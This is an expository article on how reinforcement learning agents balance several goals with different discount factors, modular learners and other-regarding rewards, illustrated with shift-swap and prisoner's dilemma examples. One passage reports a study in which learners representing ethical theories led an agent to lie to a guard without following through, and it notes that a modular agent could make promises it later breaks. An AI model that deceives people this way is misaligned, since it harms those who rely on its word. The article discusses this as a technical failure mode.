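In the shift request, a concession brings a benefit almost at once, because someone works on Saturday. Trust brings small benefits at every later meeting, when the colleague answers a message or believes a promise. A discount factor that suits the first goal removes most of the value of the second. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets out a common reading of the discount factor as the probability that an episode continues for another step. If a negotiation has a 50% chance of lasting another day and a working relationship has a 90% chance, their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and they last 2 and 10 days on average. This reading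 helps in choosing a factor for each goal separately, but Feinberg and Shwartz warn in *Mixed Criteria* that a sum of goals with different discount factors can't, in general, be read as one problem with several time scales.

People also consistently discount food, drugs and sex more steeply than money, according to *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* (Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer, 2024). None of these is much like a colleague's trust, so this is indirect evidence about how people discount social goals.

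Researchers differ on whether to give each goal its own discount factor in the formal model. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) define a problem with several goals but a single discount factor, while *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a separate one for each goal.

### The plan to start tomorrow

The computer scientist Silviu Pitis published an example in 2023 that shows what can go wrong. Each day an agent either plays or works. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent wants the highest total of the two returns. A reward that repeats every day forever has a return of the reward divided by 1 − γ, which gives these values:

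| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Playing tomorrow as well would add 0.25 but cost 0.27 of work.

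The next morning the agent plans again. The day it had planned to start work is now today, so play is back to its full 0.5 and work to 0.3, and the best plan is again to play today and work from tomorrow. This happens every morning, so the agent plays forever and gets 1.00, the worst total in the table. It never makes an arithmetic error or learns anything that would justify changing its plan.

In a social version of this example, play is pressing a colleague for a concession and work is treating them considerately. The agent presses today because one more concession is worth having, and it intends to be considerate from tomorrow. It makes the same choice every day, so it never treats the colleague considerately.

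An agent can behave like this without making explicit plans. Suppose a modular agent has one learner for play and one for work, each with its own discount factor, and adds their action values. In the play learner, playing has a value 0.5 higher than working, while in the work learner, working has a value 0.3 higher than playing. The total value of playing is therefore 0.2 higher than that of working every day.

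Foresight alone doesn't solve the problem either. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, contrasts a naive planner, who recalculates at each date, with a sophisticated one, who knows its preferences will shift and chooses the best path among those it would actually follow. In this example, an agent that correctly predicts it will play tomorrow still gains 0.2 by playing today. It would need a way to bind itself or make tomorrow's choice depend on today's.

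A fixed rule also falls short, because an agent that plays with the same probability every day gets some average of 1.00 and 3.00. Its best option is to always work and miss the extra 0.20. Feinberg and Shwartz studied such problems well before Pitis. According to the abstract of their *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, there may be no fixed rule that comes arbitrarily close to the best return when the discount factors differ. But if there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal strategy becomes fixed after a certain time, as "play once, then work" does on the second day.

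### Why add the goals at all?

Pitis bases the sum on Harsanyi's theorem that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and puts goals in place of people. The theorem assumes that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon call this condition *Pareto indifference* in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*.

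A coin toss shows why the result is a sum. Suppose one option gives two goals the values (10, 0) and another gives them (0, 10). Tossing a fair coin between the options gives each goal an expected value of 5, so Pareto indifference requires the agent to rate the toss the same as a guaranteed (5, 5). Expected utility requires it to rate the toss midway between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so its rating of (5, 5) must also lie midway between them. The same reasoning applies to any two options and any odds, so the overall rating must change in a straight line between them, and only a weighted sum does this everywhere. Indifference alone would permit a negative weight. Ruling that out requires the stronger condition that improving one goal with no loss on the others never makes an option worse.

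Harsanyi's claim that the theorem supports utilitarianism has drawn more criticism than the mathematics. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount the economist Amartya Sen's complaint that the result is hardly relevant to social ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the theorem adds up utility numbers and it isn't obvious that these measure anyone's well-being. The objection matters less for an agent whose designer chose the numbers. It still applies if one of the goals is supposed to be the colleague's welfare, because the theorem does not determine how to measure that welfare or how heavily to weight it.

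### Why the discount factors must match

Pitis asks what form an agent's overall preferences could take under a few reasonable conditions. The preferences are over *prospects*, each a state together with a plan for acting from it. The first condition is that each goal's preferences, and the agent's own, obey the four axioms of expected utility that also appear in the debate over the reward hypothesis. Another condition, Pareto indifference, requires the agent to be indifferent between two prospects if they rank equally under every goal.

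The procrastinating agent violates *dynamic consistency*, which requires an agent to rank two plans that begin with the same action the same way before and after taking that action. On the first day, having decided to play, the agent prefers working on the second day to playing again, by 3.20 to 3.18. On the second day, it prefers playing to working, by 3.20 to 3.00.

Two technical conditions also require that a plan's value not depend on what it prescribes for situations that can never arise, and that the sufficiently distant future have a negligible effect. Finally, the preferences are Markovian, meaning they depend on the current state and the plan but not on how the agent reached that state.

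Pitis proves that no overall preferences can meet all these conditions while giving weight to goals with different discount factors, except in special cases where the goals' values can't vary independently.

The proof compares two ways of writing the same value. Harsanyi's theorem makes the overall value a weighted sum of the goals' values. Dynamic consistency and the other conditions on the agent's own preferences make it today's overall reward, R, plus tomorrow's overall value multiplied by an overall discount factor, Γ. With two goals, and leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the argument:

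w₁(R₁ + γ₁V₁) + w₂(R₂ + γ₂V₂) = R + Γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the two goals' values from tomorrow onwards. If today's action stays the same but the later plan changes so that V₁ rises by 1 and V₂ is unchanged, the left side rises by w₁γ₁ and the right side by w₁Γ, so Γ must equal γ₁. Changing only V₂ shows that Γ must also equal γ₂. Both can be true only if the two discount factors are equal or one of the weights is zero. The weighted sum, which Skalse and Abate found to be the only way to combine several goals into one Markov reward, therefore also fails when the goals have different discount factors.

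### Weights that remember

Pitis's repair keeps dynamic consistency and gives up the assumption that history doesn't matter. The agent carries one extra number for each goal, y, which serves as its current weight. The designer picks any overall discount factor γ. After each step, the agent multiplies every goal's y by that goal's discount factor and divides it by γ:

yᵢ → yᵢ × γᵢ/γ

The reward at each step is the sum of the goals' rewards, each multiplied by its current weight y. In the example, both weights start at 1 and γ is 0.9. Work keeps a weight of 1, while play's weight falls to 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, on the second day. A day of play is then worth 0.28 and a day of work 0.30, so the agent works, as it planned to, and the gap widens every day after that.

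Because y is now part of the state, standard algorithms can train the agent. Feinberg and Shwartz describe a similar reduction, in which adding time to the state turns a sum of differently discounted rewards into an ordinary problem with one discount factor. Tracking time is enough when each goal's discount factor is constant, but Pitis also allows discount factors that depend on what happens, which require the history-tracking weights. These weights follow a formula, unlike those of language agents that shift their goal weights in response to what the other party says in a conversation.

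Economists had already made a version of this argument. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) study groups that share a stream of consumption, and say that the members could be "different motives within one individual". In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. If each can receive 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow, their discounted utilities total 20 for today and 19.5 for tomorrow. If both dates are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so waiting is better. Jackson and Yariv prove that whenever members' discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must either be time inconsistent or follow one member.

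Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the proof relies on an unstated assumption of *time invariance*, meaning that the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. Without that assumption, the group can be consistent, but only if each member's weight shrinks over time in proportion to their own discount factor. Pitis later gave the same rule for goals.

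Millner and Heal also dispute Jackson and Yariv's laboratory evidence. In the experiment, subjects made choices on behalf of other people with different discount factors. About three quarters favoured the near term more strongly when it was immediate, and fewer than 2% were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's test. But Millner and Heal point out that subjects made each choice only once, at the start, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have gone back on a plan.

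### What the patient goal takes over

Pakhnin shows a long-term drawback of this repair: the most patient party eventually dominates any such weighted sum, however small its lead in patience. In the example, play has 5% of the total weight after five days and 0.3% after ten. By then, the agent would take a day off work only if a day of play were worth more than 107, over 200 times its usual value.

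Millner and Heal give an example that makes this seem fair. Ada and Bertha, twins aged 60, inherit a fortune and receive equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner dividing the money again at that point would ignore the past and split what was left equally, so Ada would get some of Bertha's savings. A consistent planner would let Bertha keep her savings, because Ada has already had her share.

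Millner and Heal's second case involves oil revenues shared across generations. The people who are impatient in fifty years' time will be different from those who benefited from impatience at the start. Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own weights afresh, but they mean this as a prediction about behaviour, not an ethical ideal.

Pitis proposes *historical discounting* for cases of this kind. The distant past gradually loses its influence on the weights, so the goals of later generations aren't bound by a balance that earlier ones set. This gives up some dynamic consistency. A crude version, with numbers invented here, would reset both weights every ten days. The agent would play on the first day of each period and work on the other nine. Judged from the first day, this is worth 3.04, compared with 3.20 for the best plan and 1.00 for the agent that starts afresh every morning.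 It is still inconsistent, because the agent plays on the eleventh day, when the best plan as judged from the first day would have it work.

The twins are the better comparison for an agent that deals with the same colleague for years, and there is a good case for letting its weights depend on past interactions. An agent that meets a new colleague each month is closer to the oil case. Resetting its weights would be fairer to each new colleague, because the early concessions went to someone else.

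### Which assumption to give up

The simplest solution is to give every goal the same discount factor. This makes the agent consistent, but it changes what the goals mean. In Pitis's example, a shared factor of 0.9 makes "always play" worth 5 and "always work" worth 3, so the agent plays forever and has no reason to change its plan. Raising the weight on work above five thirds makes it work forever, but no weights make it play once and then work.

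Weakening Pareto indifference looks less promising. If two plans are equally good on every goal, an agent has no obvious reason to prefer one, unless it cares about something other than the listed goals. Small departures may also achieve little, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a group violates the Pareto conditions only slightly, its preferences remain approximately a weighted sum.

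Other economists change the form of the preferences. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers gambles over when a reward will arrive. It finds that a group with ordinary discounted expected utility must copy one of its members if it respects the Pareto condition, but that a different way of evaluating such gambles avoids this. Hayashi models a planner with time-consistent preferences who is tempted to adopt the majority's opinion and must exercise self-control. A designer could also reject the independence axiom, as anyone who wants a worst-goal rule must, but Harsanyi's argument for adding the goals would then no longer apply.

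Indifference to history seems the easiest of these assumptions to drop. It mainly simplifies the learning algorithm, and replacing it requires one number per goal. The reasons for dropping dynamic consistency apply only when the people whose goals the agent serves change over time.

A related experiment suggests that the choice affects performance. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) trained game-playing agents with *hyperbolic* discounting, under which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value, or a similar fraction. Averaging γᵗ over all discount factors γ between 0 and 1 gives the same formula, so a hyperbolic agent resembles one with many equally weighted goals, one for each discount factor. An earlier method used one fixed rule throughout the game, which makes the agent inconsistent in the same way as the procrastinator. Moghimi and colleagues let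 the rule change as time passed, and their agents performed notably better on a benchmark of Atari games than agents trained by the earlier method. However, all the horizons in those games applied to the same score, so no goal could gain at another's expense.

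## One learner per goal, competing for control of the same action

Pitis's agent tracks a weight for each goal but still learns from a single combined reward. In a modular agent, each learner solves a simpler problem, often with a limited view of the surroundings. But the agent needs a rule for turning several sets of action values into one action, and the learners have to estimate those values correctly even though none of them fully controls the action.

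### Summing, winning and bidding

Suppose the shift agent can send one of three messages, with these invented action values:

| Message | Shift learner | Relationship learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the colleague of a favour | 7 | −4 | 3 |
| Offer to swap shifts | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Ask whether anyone else is free | 3 | 4 | 7 |

*Q-decomposition*, which Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars introduced in 2003, chooses the action with the highest summed value, here the offer. The method applies when the overall reward is the sum of the separate rewards, so it can't give one goal strict priority over another. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gets around this limit by first transforming the goals so that adding their values respects the priorities. *Greatest-mass Q-learning* also adds action values, but trains each learner by ordinary Q-learning,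 as though no other learner existed.

A winner-takes-all rule lets one learner choose alone. If the learner with the highest action value wins, the shift learner's 7 beats the relationship learner's 4 and the agent sends the reminder. *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) instead gives control to the learner that would lose the most value if the other chose. The shift learner would lose 4 points, from 7 to 3, while the relationship learner would lose 8. The relationship learner therefore wins, and the agent asks whether anyone else is free.

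The three rules thus pick three different messages from the same table, and they respond differently to scale. If the relationship values shrink to 40%, the relationship learner can lose only 3.2 points, so W-learning switches to the reminder, while the offer still has the highest sum. No rescaling could make either winner-takes-all rule choose the offer, because neither learner ranks it first.

A learner doesn't need access to the others' values to work out what it stands to lose. In W-learning, whenever another learner gets its way, the losing learner compares the return it had predicted for its own action with what happened instead. Its weight W moves towards the difference:

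W → Q(x, a) − (r + γ max Q(y, b))

Here a is the action the learner proposed in state x, r is the reward it received, and the last term is the value of its best action b in the next state y. The winner's weight is left unchanged. A learner loses nothing when its own action is taken, so updating the winner's weight would push it towards zero, and the winner would keep changing forever.

In an auction, each learner submits a bid along with its proposed action, and the highest bidder controls the agent for a while. The bid can reflect the same potential loss as in W-learning. Bidding reduces a learner's reward, which discourages it from bidding the maximum every time.

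### When each learner expects to be in charge

Ordinary Q-learning moves the value of an action towards

rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

which is learner i's reward plus the discounted value of its own best action in the next state. In a modular agent, a different learner may get its way in that state, so the estimate is often too high. Researchers call this mistake the *illusion of control*.

It can stop an agent from doing anything useful. Suppose the shift agent can also remark on the weather, which changes nothing, and that γ is 0.9. The shift learner gives the remark a value of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, assuming the agent will send the reminder next. The relationship learner gives it 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, assuming the agent will ask about other colleagues next. The total of 9.9 is higher than the offer's 8, so the agent remarks on the weather. The values are the same on the next turn, so it does this again.

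Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call a state like this an *attractor*. Adding randomness to the agent's choices doesn't help, because the agent isn't stuck on a tie. In one of their examples, an agent stands next to a wall, with a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Moving towards one fruit means moving away from the other two. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, walking into the wall has a total value of 2.43 and a step towards any fruit has a total of 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely. The same happens for any γ between 0.5 and 1.

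Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if, for every learner, no action is worse than wasting a turn. Some scheduling problems meet this condition, since work on one job only delays the others. A relationship usually wouldn't, because a blunt reminder does more harm than a delay. A low enough discount factor also rules out attractors when the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative. With four possible moves, the factor must be a third or less, which would give almost no weight to benefits that arrive over months.

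A better remedy is to train each learner on the action that the whole agent will take next. If a* is the action with the highest total in the next state, the target becomes

rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a*)

The weather remark is now worth 0.9 × 6 to the shift learner and 0.9 × 2 to the relationship learner, because the offer comes next. Its total is 7.2, less than the offer's 8, so the agent makes the offer straight away. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Russell and Zimdars adopted this kind of update after constructing a counterexample in which separate Q-learners produced a suboptimal policy. Laroche and colleagues prove that the update leads to the best overall policy if every learner sees the full state. When learners see only part of the state, each has to guess what the agent will do next, and the guarantee no longer applies.

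Laroche and colleagues compared these approaches in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with randomly placed fruit and two randomly moving ghosts. The agent had a learner for each position where a fruit could appear. With γ at 0.9 and learners updated as if each one controlled the agent, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With the same γ and the corrected update, it played almost perfectly. The uncorrected update worked just as well with γ lowered to 0.4, and it trained slightly faster. But when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the agent with the lower γ lost track of distant fruit. The corrected agent did better even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

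*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) gives an example closer to social goals, with learners that represent different ethical theories. The agent can save several people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man into its path, but it must first lie to his guard to reach him. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent often lied and then didn't push him. The learner for a theory that favours the push can assign a high value to the lie because its update assumes the push will follow, but a different theory's learner may control the next action. The agent then lies without pushing, which no single theory would recommend. When the updates used the agent's real next action, it never lied without pushing. Similarly, a relationship learner could lead the agent to make a promise that it breaks once the shift learner takes control.

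### A robot with eight goals

Humphrys compared several ways of choosing between learners in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1996). A simulated house robot had to vacuum, return to its plug, put out fires, keep strangers in view and stay out of the family's way. It scored points for each of these, and the best version of each method did as follows:

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
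|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, each learner seeing part of the state | 13.4 |
| Learned switch between learners | 13.6 |
| W-learning with the full state | 14.9 |
| Highest action value wins | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

In the negotiated version, each learner that isn't leading looks up its own value for the leader's action, so it can calculate its loss immediately. A learner with more to lose than the leader takes the lead, and this repeats until no such learner remains. With eight learners, this took 2.3 rounds on average.

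For every method in which the learners competed directly, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to search for good reward sizes, testing each combination on the robot's overall score. The single learner, which did worse than a simple hand-written program, got no comparable search, so the competing learners had an advantage that the table doesn't show. But the learned switch used five learners with untuned rewards of 0 and 1 and still scored more than twice as much as the single learner, so the search can't account for the whole gap between the modular methods and the single learner.

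Humphrys also described summing, which he called "Maximize Collective Happiness", but did not test it. He expected it to keep most learners satisfied by sacrificing a few, and to switch back and forth between goals without finishing any. He also thought that many learners with small preferences might outweigh one facing a permanent loss. This would matter for a social agent with ten minor tasks and one colleague who is about to stop speaking to it.

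The house robot's closest thing to a social goal is staying out of the family's way. But the people move through the rooms at random and ignore what the robot does, so it has no relationship with them that it could damage.

### Four bodily needs

The comparison by Dulberg and colleagues, with networks of matched size, is fairer. Their agents' rewards come from *homeostasis*, the process by which animals keep key internal states within a narrow range. An agent's *drive* D measures how far its levels are from their targets, and the reward for each step is the fall in drive. With h for a level and h* for its target, the drive is

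D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The monolithic agent's drive sums over all four needs. Each module's drive has the same form but includes only that module's need. Dulberg and colleagues set n to 4 and m to 2.

Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent could see only the three-by-three patch of the grid around it. It raised a level by moving to places rich in the matching resource, while the other levels kept falling. Each agent learned over one continuous run of 30,000 steps. The researchers chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the monolithic agent best, so that setting should not have favoured the modular one.

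Dulberg and colleagues first varied how long the agents explored. Both the monolithic and the modular agent began by acting entirely at random and reduced this to 1% of the time, over a period of between 1 and 10,000 steps. The monolithic agent did better with a longer period, but the modular agent matched or beat the best monolithic agents even when the period was a single step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's actions help the others explore. When the food module takes the agent to a new area, for instance, the water module learns about that area too.

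This could be an advantage in dealing with people, where random actions can do harm. An agent that tries out insults at random to learn their effect may not get another conversation. But the benefit depends on the modules favouring different actions, and one module's rude action still does damage even if the other modules learn from it.

The modular agent also learned faster. On average over 50 runs, it reached stable levels sooner than the monolithic agent, which overshot its targets. At step 15,000, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20. This badly disturbed the monolithic agent's other three levels, which showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent's stayed steady. Every module received all four levels as input, so the modular agent also had to handle a value that its networks had never received before.

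The drive formula may be another reason for the difference. Suppose that before the change, one level is 1 point from its target and the others are on target. Correcting the error reduces the drive from 1 to 0, so the monolithic agent and the relevant module each earn a reward of 1. After the change, the fixed level is 15 points from its target and adds 15⁴, or 50,625, inside the monolithic agent's square root. Correcting the same 1-point error now reduces the monolithic agent's drive from √50,626 to √50,625, which earns it about 0.002, while the module still earns 1.

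If the published formula still applied after the change, the monolithic agent lost nearly all its reward for looking after the other three needs. The loss of reward from the fixed level itself doesn't explain the effect on those three. A monolithic agent rewarded for the sum of the modules' drives would not have had this problem and would be the right comparison for the modular agent.

The formulas also differ before the change. If one of the four needs is 4 points from its target and the others are satisfied, the monolithic drive is 16. If all four needs are 2 points away, it is 8. The modules' drives add up to 16 in both cases. The researchers judged both agents by the total distance from the targets, which is 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. Neither agent's reward matches that measure. This mismatch could also have affected the results on exploration and speed, though it's hard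 to say by how much.

The same group's longer article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, reports in its abstract that modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew. The abstract attributes their robustness to built-in exploration and more efficient representations. It describes the monolithic agents as using "a single aggregate measure of success" but doesn't mention the difference in reward formulas as a possible explanation.

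An experiment by Laroche and colleagues supports the idea that separate values are easier to learn. They trained networks on only 1,000 examples to estimate the value of positions in a small grid with five fruits. Networks trained on values computed as if each learner were in charge learned more easily and played better than networks trained on values for the ordinary combined objective, even though the combined values lead to much better play in principle. Giving each fruit its own output sped up learning further. The advantage largely disappeared as the discount factor γ approached 1, because of attractors. Each of Dulberg and colleagues' modules is a standard Q-learner and therefore prone to the same mistake, but the mistake has limited effects at a discount factor of 0.5.

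### An auction between goals

In the experiments so far, the set of goals is fixed. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) presents an agent whose goals can appear and disappear while it runs. The main example is a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Every hungry cat gets its own policy, which proposes a movement and submits a bid. The highest bidder controls the robot for a fixed number of steps, and then the policies bid again.

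The penalty for a bid is the bid multiplied by a penalty rate ρ. In the *winner-pays* version only the winning policy receives this penalty, and in the *all-pay* version every policy does. The policies learn by PPO while competing against each other, so their experience includes rounds they lose, which should protect them from the illusion of control.

Shabadi and Mallik define a policy's *control gain* as its expected return if it wins the next round, minus its lowest expected return if another policy wins. In the table of messages, the shift learner's control gain is 4 and the relationship learner's is 8, the same as their potential losses under W-learning. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and bids are whole numbers. The shift learner would make a loss by bidding more than 40, because its control gain is only 4. The relationship learner can bid 41, which takes 4.1 off its return, and still gain 3.9.

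Theorem 1 states this result for a single winner-pays round. In any equilibrium where the policies don't randomise their bids, the policy with the highest control gain wins. The theorem requires that this gain exceed every other policy's by more than ρ, and that paying the maximum bid would cost more than any policy's control gain. In the example, the maximum would have to be over 80.

Theorem 2 covers all-pay auctions with at least three policies and a clear first and second place. Here the policies must randomise, because a predictable bid is either easy to beat or needlessly expensive. If the two largest gains are G₁ and G₂, the policy with the largest gain wins with probability

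1 − G₂ / (2G₁)

If the three goals had gains of 8, 4 and 1, the relationship learner would win 75% of the time. If the top two gains were almost equal, it would win close to half the time. Neither theorem guarantees the highest total reward across goals. In both, the auction favours the goal with the most at stake in the current round.

The conditions also don't seem to hold in the main experiment. Shabadi and Mallik set the maximum bid in the cat shelter to 6 and ρ to 0.1, so the penalty for a bid could not exceed 0.6. The robot gained 50 points for feeding a cat and lost 50 for failing to feed it in time, so the control gain for a cat about to leave could be far larger than 0.6. Several urgent policies might then all bid the maximum, and the winner would be decided by chance. The theorems give a reason to expect the penalty to help, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.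 Without a penalty, all the policies overbid and the robot fed fewer cats. When the penalty was too high, the policies mostly stopped bidding.

The shelter is a grid of 30 by 30 squares with up to eight moving cats, each of which leaves after 200 steps if the robot hasn't fed it. The score is the number of cats fed minus the number that left hungry. Shabadi and Mallik also tested two Atari games, Assault and Air-Raid, with a separate policy for each enemy ship. Averages over ten runs were:

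| Method | Cat Feeder | Assault | Air-Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Winner-pays auction | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |
| Single policy trained with PPO | −51.6 to −14.2 | 359 | 3,549 |

The range for the single policy in Cat Feeder covers three versions of its reward. With only rewards for feeding cats and penalties for losing them, it scored −51.6. An extra reward for approaching the cat with the least time left raised the score to −47.6, and one for approaching the nearest cat raised it to −14.2, although that version's results varied widely between runs.

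Part of the auction's advantage may come from these extra rewards. Each policy in the auction has one cat, so the designers can reward it for getting closer to that cat. With a single policy, they have to guess which cat it should approach. This benefit comes from using separate learners rather than from the auction itself. The single policy did get the same number of training samples, and the researchers ran 40 trials to tune its settings.

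Assault suggests more clearly that the auction itself sometimes matters little. Most bids in that game were 0, so ties were common and the agent chose between the tied policies at random. It still scored about 60% more than the single policy. Shabadi and Mallik think the single policy had trouble with credit assignment, because it saw one frame at a time and couldn't easily connect a shot with the later destruction of a ship. In Air-Raid, where the agents saw four frames together, the auction agent scored only about 10% more. Giving the single policy better information may therefore remove much of the gap.

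Deep W-learning's poor results are surprising given Humphrys's results. The method trains a separate network to estimate how much each policy loses when another is in control. Shabadi and Mallik explain that all the goals in their environments have similar values and long horizons, so these losses are small at most steps and give little basis for choosing between policies.

The researchers also tested the auction with more goals than it had in training. A policy trained alongside at most seven others still performed well with up to 14 cats, because they could add copies of it. Each copy receives a fixed-size summary of all the current goals, however many there are. But every new goal was another cat to feed, which in the shift example would be like adding a second shift to fill, not a new kind of goal such as reducing overtime.

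Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge a flaw in choosing the most urgent goal. If one cat is about to leave from one corner and several less urgent cats are in the opposite corner, the robot may go to the single cat even when feeding the group would earn more. Suppose the single cat has a control gain of 8 and each of five others has a gain of 3. The single cat wins the auction, although the group's gains total 15. Adding the values could send the robot to the group, but it creates the problem Humphrys expected, in which many small preferences outweigh one permanent loss. Shabadi and Mallik suggest adding something like a majority vote to the auction.

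Which flaw is worse depends on what the agent can repair. If the isolated goal is to keep a friendship that one more slight would end, there is a good case for letting that goal control the action. If the goal is to meet a recurring deadline, the agent could spend every day on urgent tasks and never do the small favours that sustain its relationships.

### From needs and targets to social goals

None of these needs and targets is social. The resources in Dulberg and colleagues' grid never ran out, the cats didn't remember which of them the robot had neglected, and trust played no part in dealing with the enemy ships. The results support using separate learners for goals that compete for an agent's time, but they would carry over to social goals only if several other conditions also held.

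Each learner would need its own reliable reward. A simulated body's levels are known exactly, and a robot can detect when it has reached a cat, but an agent can only estimate a colleague's goodwill. If its relationship learner is rewarded for thank-yous, a modular design will pursue thank-yous more efficiently without improving the relationship.

The learners' values would also have to be comparable. Dulberg and colleagues gave all four needs the same target and starting level, and Shabadi and Mallik's policies all pursued the same kind of goal with the same rewards. Covering a shift and keeping a friend have no common scale. In Humphrys's experiment, where the goals differed, the reward sizes in the best combination ranged from 0.01 to 1, and Humphrys needed a search guided by an overall score to find them. The designer of a modular system therefore still has to decide how much each goal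 matters. An auction doesn't remove that decision, because a learner with rewards ten times as large can bid ten times as high.

The other party would have to tolerate changes in which learner has control. A robot that abandons one cat for another loses only time, but a colleague who gets five demanding messages from the shift learner and then five apologetic ones from the relationship learner sees one erratic agent. The inconsistency could do more damage than either learner's policy alone, and a learner that sees only its own part of the state may be unable to predict it.

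The colleague may also be learning. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, Shtossel and Kaminka (2026) tested modular agents among other learners, using simulated groups of robots that collect items and must avoid colliding. Each robot had eight small learners, one for each direction in which it could sense a neighbour. These performed about as well as a learner that considered all directions together, and needed far less memory. This is some evidence that modular agents can cope with partners whose behaviour changes. But all eight learners received the same reward, and the robots shared a common goal, so the experiment involved no conflict between a robot's own task and its treatment of others.

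Finally, the learners would have to account for rewards much further in the future. Dulberg and colleagues' discount factor of 0.5 reduces a reward ten steps away to about a thousandth of its value, but the benefits of trust may take hundreds of interactions to appear. Learners also make their worst mistakes over long horizons when each expects to control the agent's future actions. A modular agent with a relationship to maintain would therefore need learners that predict what the whole agent will do, including when it will put other goals ahead of the relationship.

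## Rewarding an agent for what happens to others

The most direct way to give an agent a social goal is to include someone else's results in its reward. Researchers usually study such rewards in *mixed-motive games*, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the best-known one, the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

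Now suppose the agent's reward is its own payoff plus λ times its partner's, which is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on itself:

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Reward at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 + 3λ | 4.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 5λ | 2.5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 + λ | 1.5 |

Against a defector, cooperating is better when 5λ is greater than 1 + λ, so λ must exceed 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is better when 3 + 3λ is greater than 5, so λ must exceed 2/3. The second threshold is higher because cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, while cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4.

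The agent always defects when λ is below 1/4 and always cooperates when it is above 2/3. In between, it cooperates with partners who defect and defects against partners who cooperate, which is the opposite of reciprocity. If two agents both have λ at 0.5 and don't randomise, one gets 5 and the other gets 0 in every stable outcome. If they can randomise, there is also a stable outcome in which each cooperates two thirds of the time. A moderate concern for others can raise the total payoff from 2 to 5 and give all of it to one player.

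The width of this middle range depends on the payoffs. If they were 4, 3, 2 and 1, both thresholds would be 1/2 and the range would disappear, so a designer can't predict an agent's behavior from λ alone. These thresholds apply only to a single round. In repeated play, even a selfish agent may have reason to cooperate if its partner would otherwise retaliate.

### Penalties for being ahead or behind

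*Inequity aversion*, a model from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, penalises differences between payoffs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned it into a reward for learning agents. With N players, agent i receives

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The first sum adds up how far the agent is behind each of the others, and the second adds up how far it is ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe α and β as simple models of envy and guilt.

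In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − 5β, so cooperating is better once β exceeds 0.4. Cooperating with a defector yields −5α, which is always worse than the 1 from defecting. An agent with β above 0.4 therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, which no value of λ can produce. But mutual defection remains stable, since it leaves neither agent ahead.

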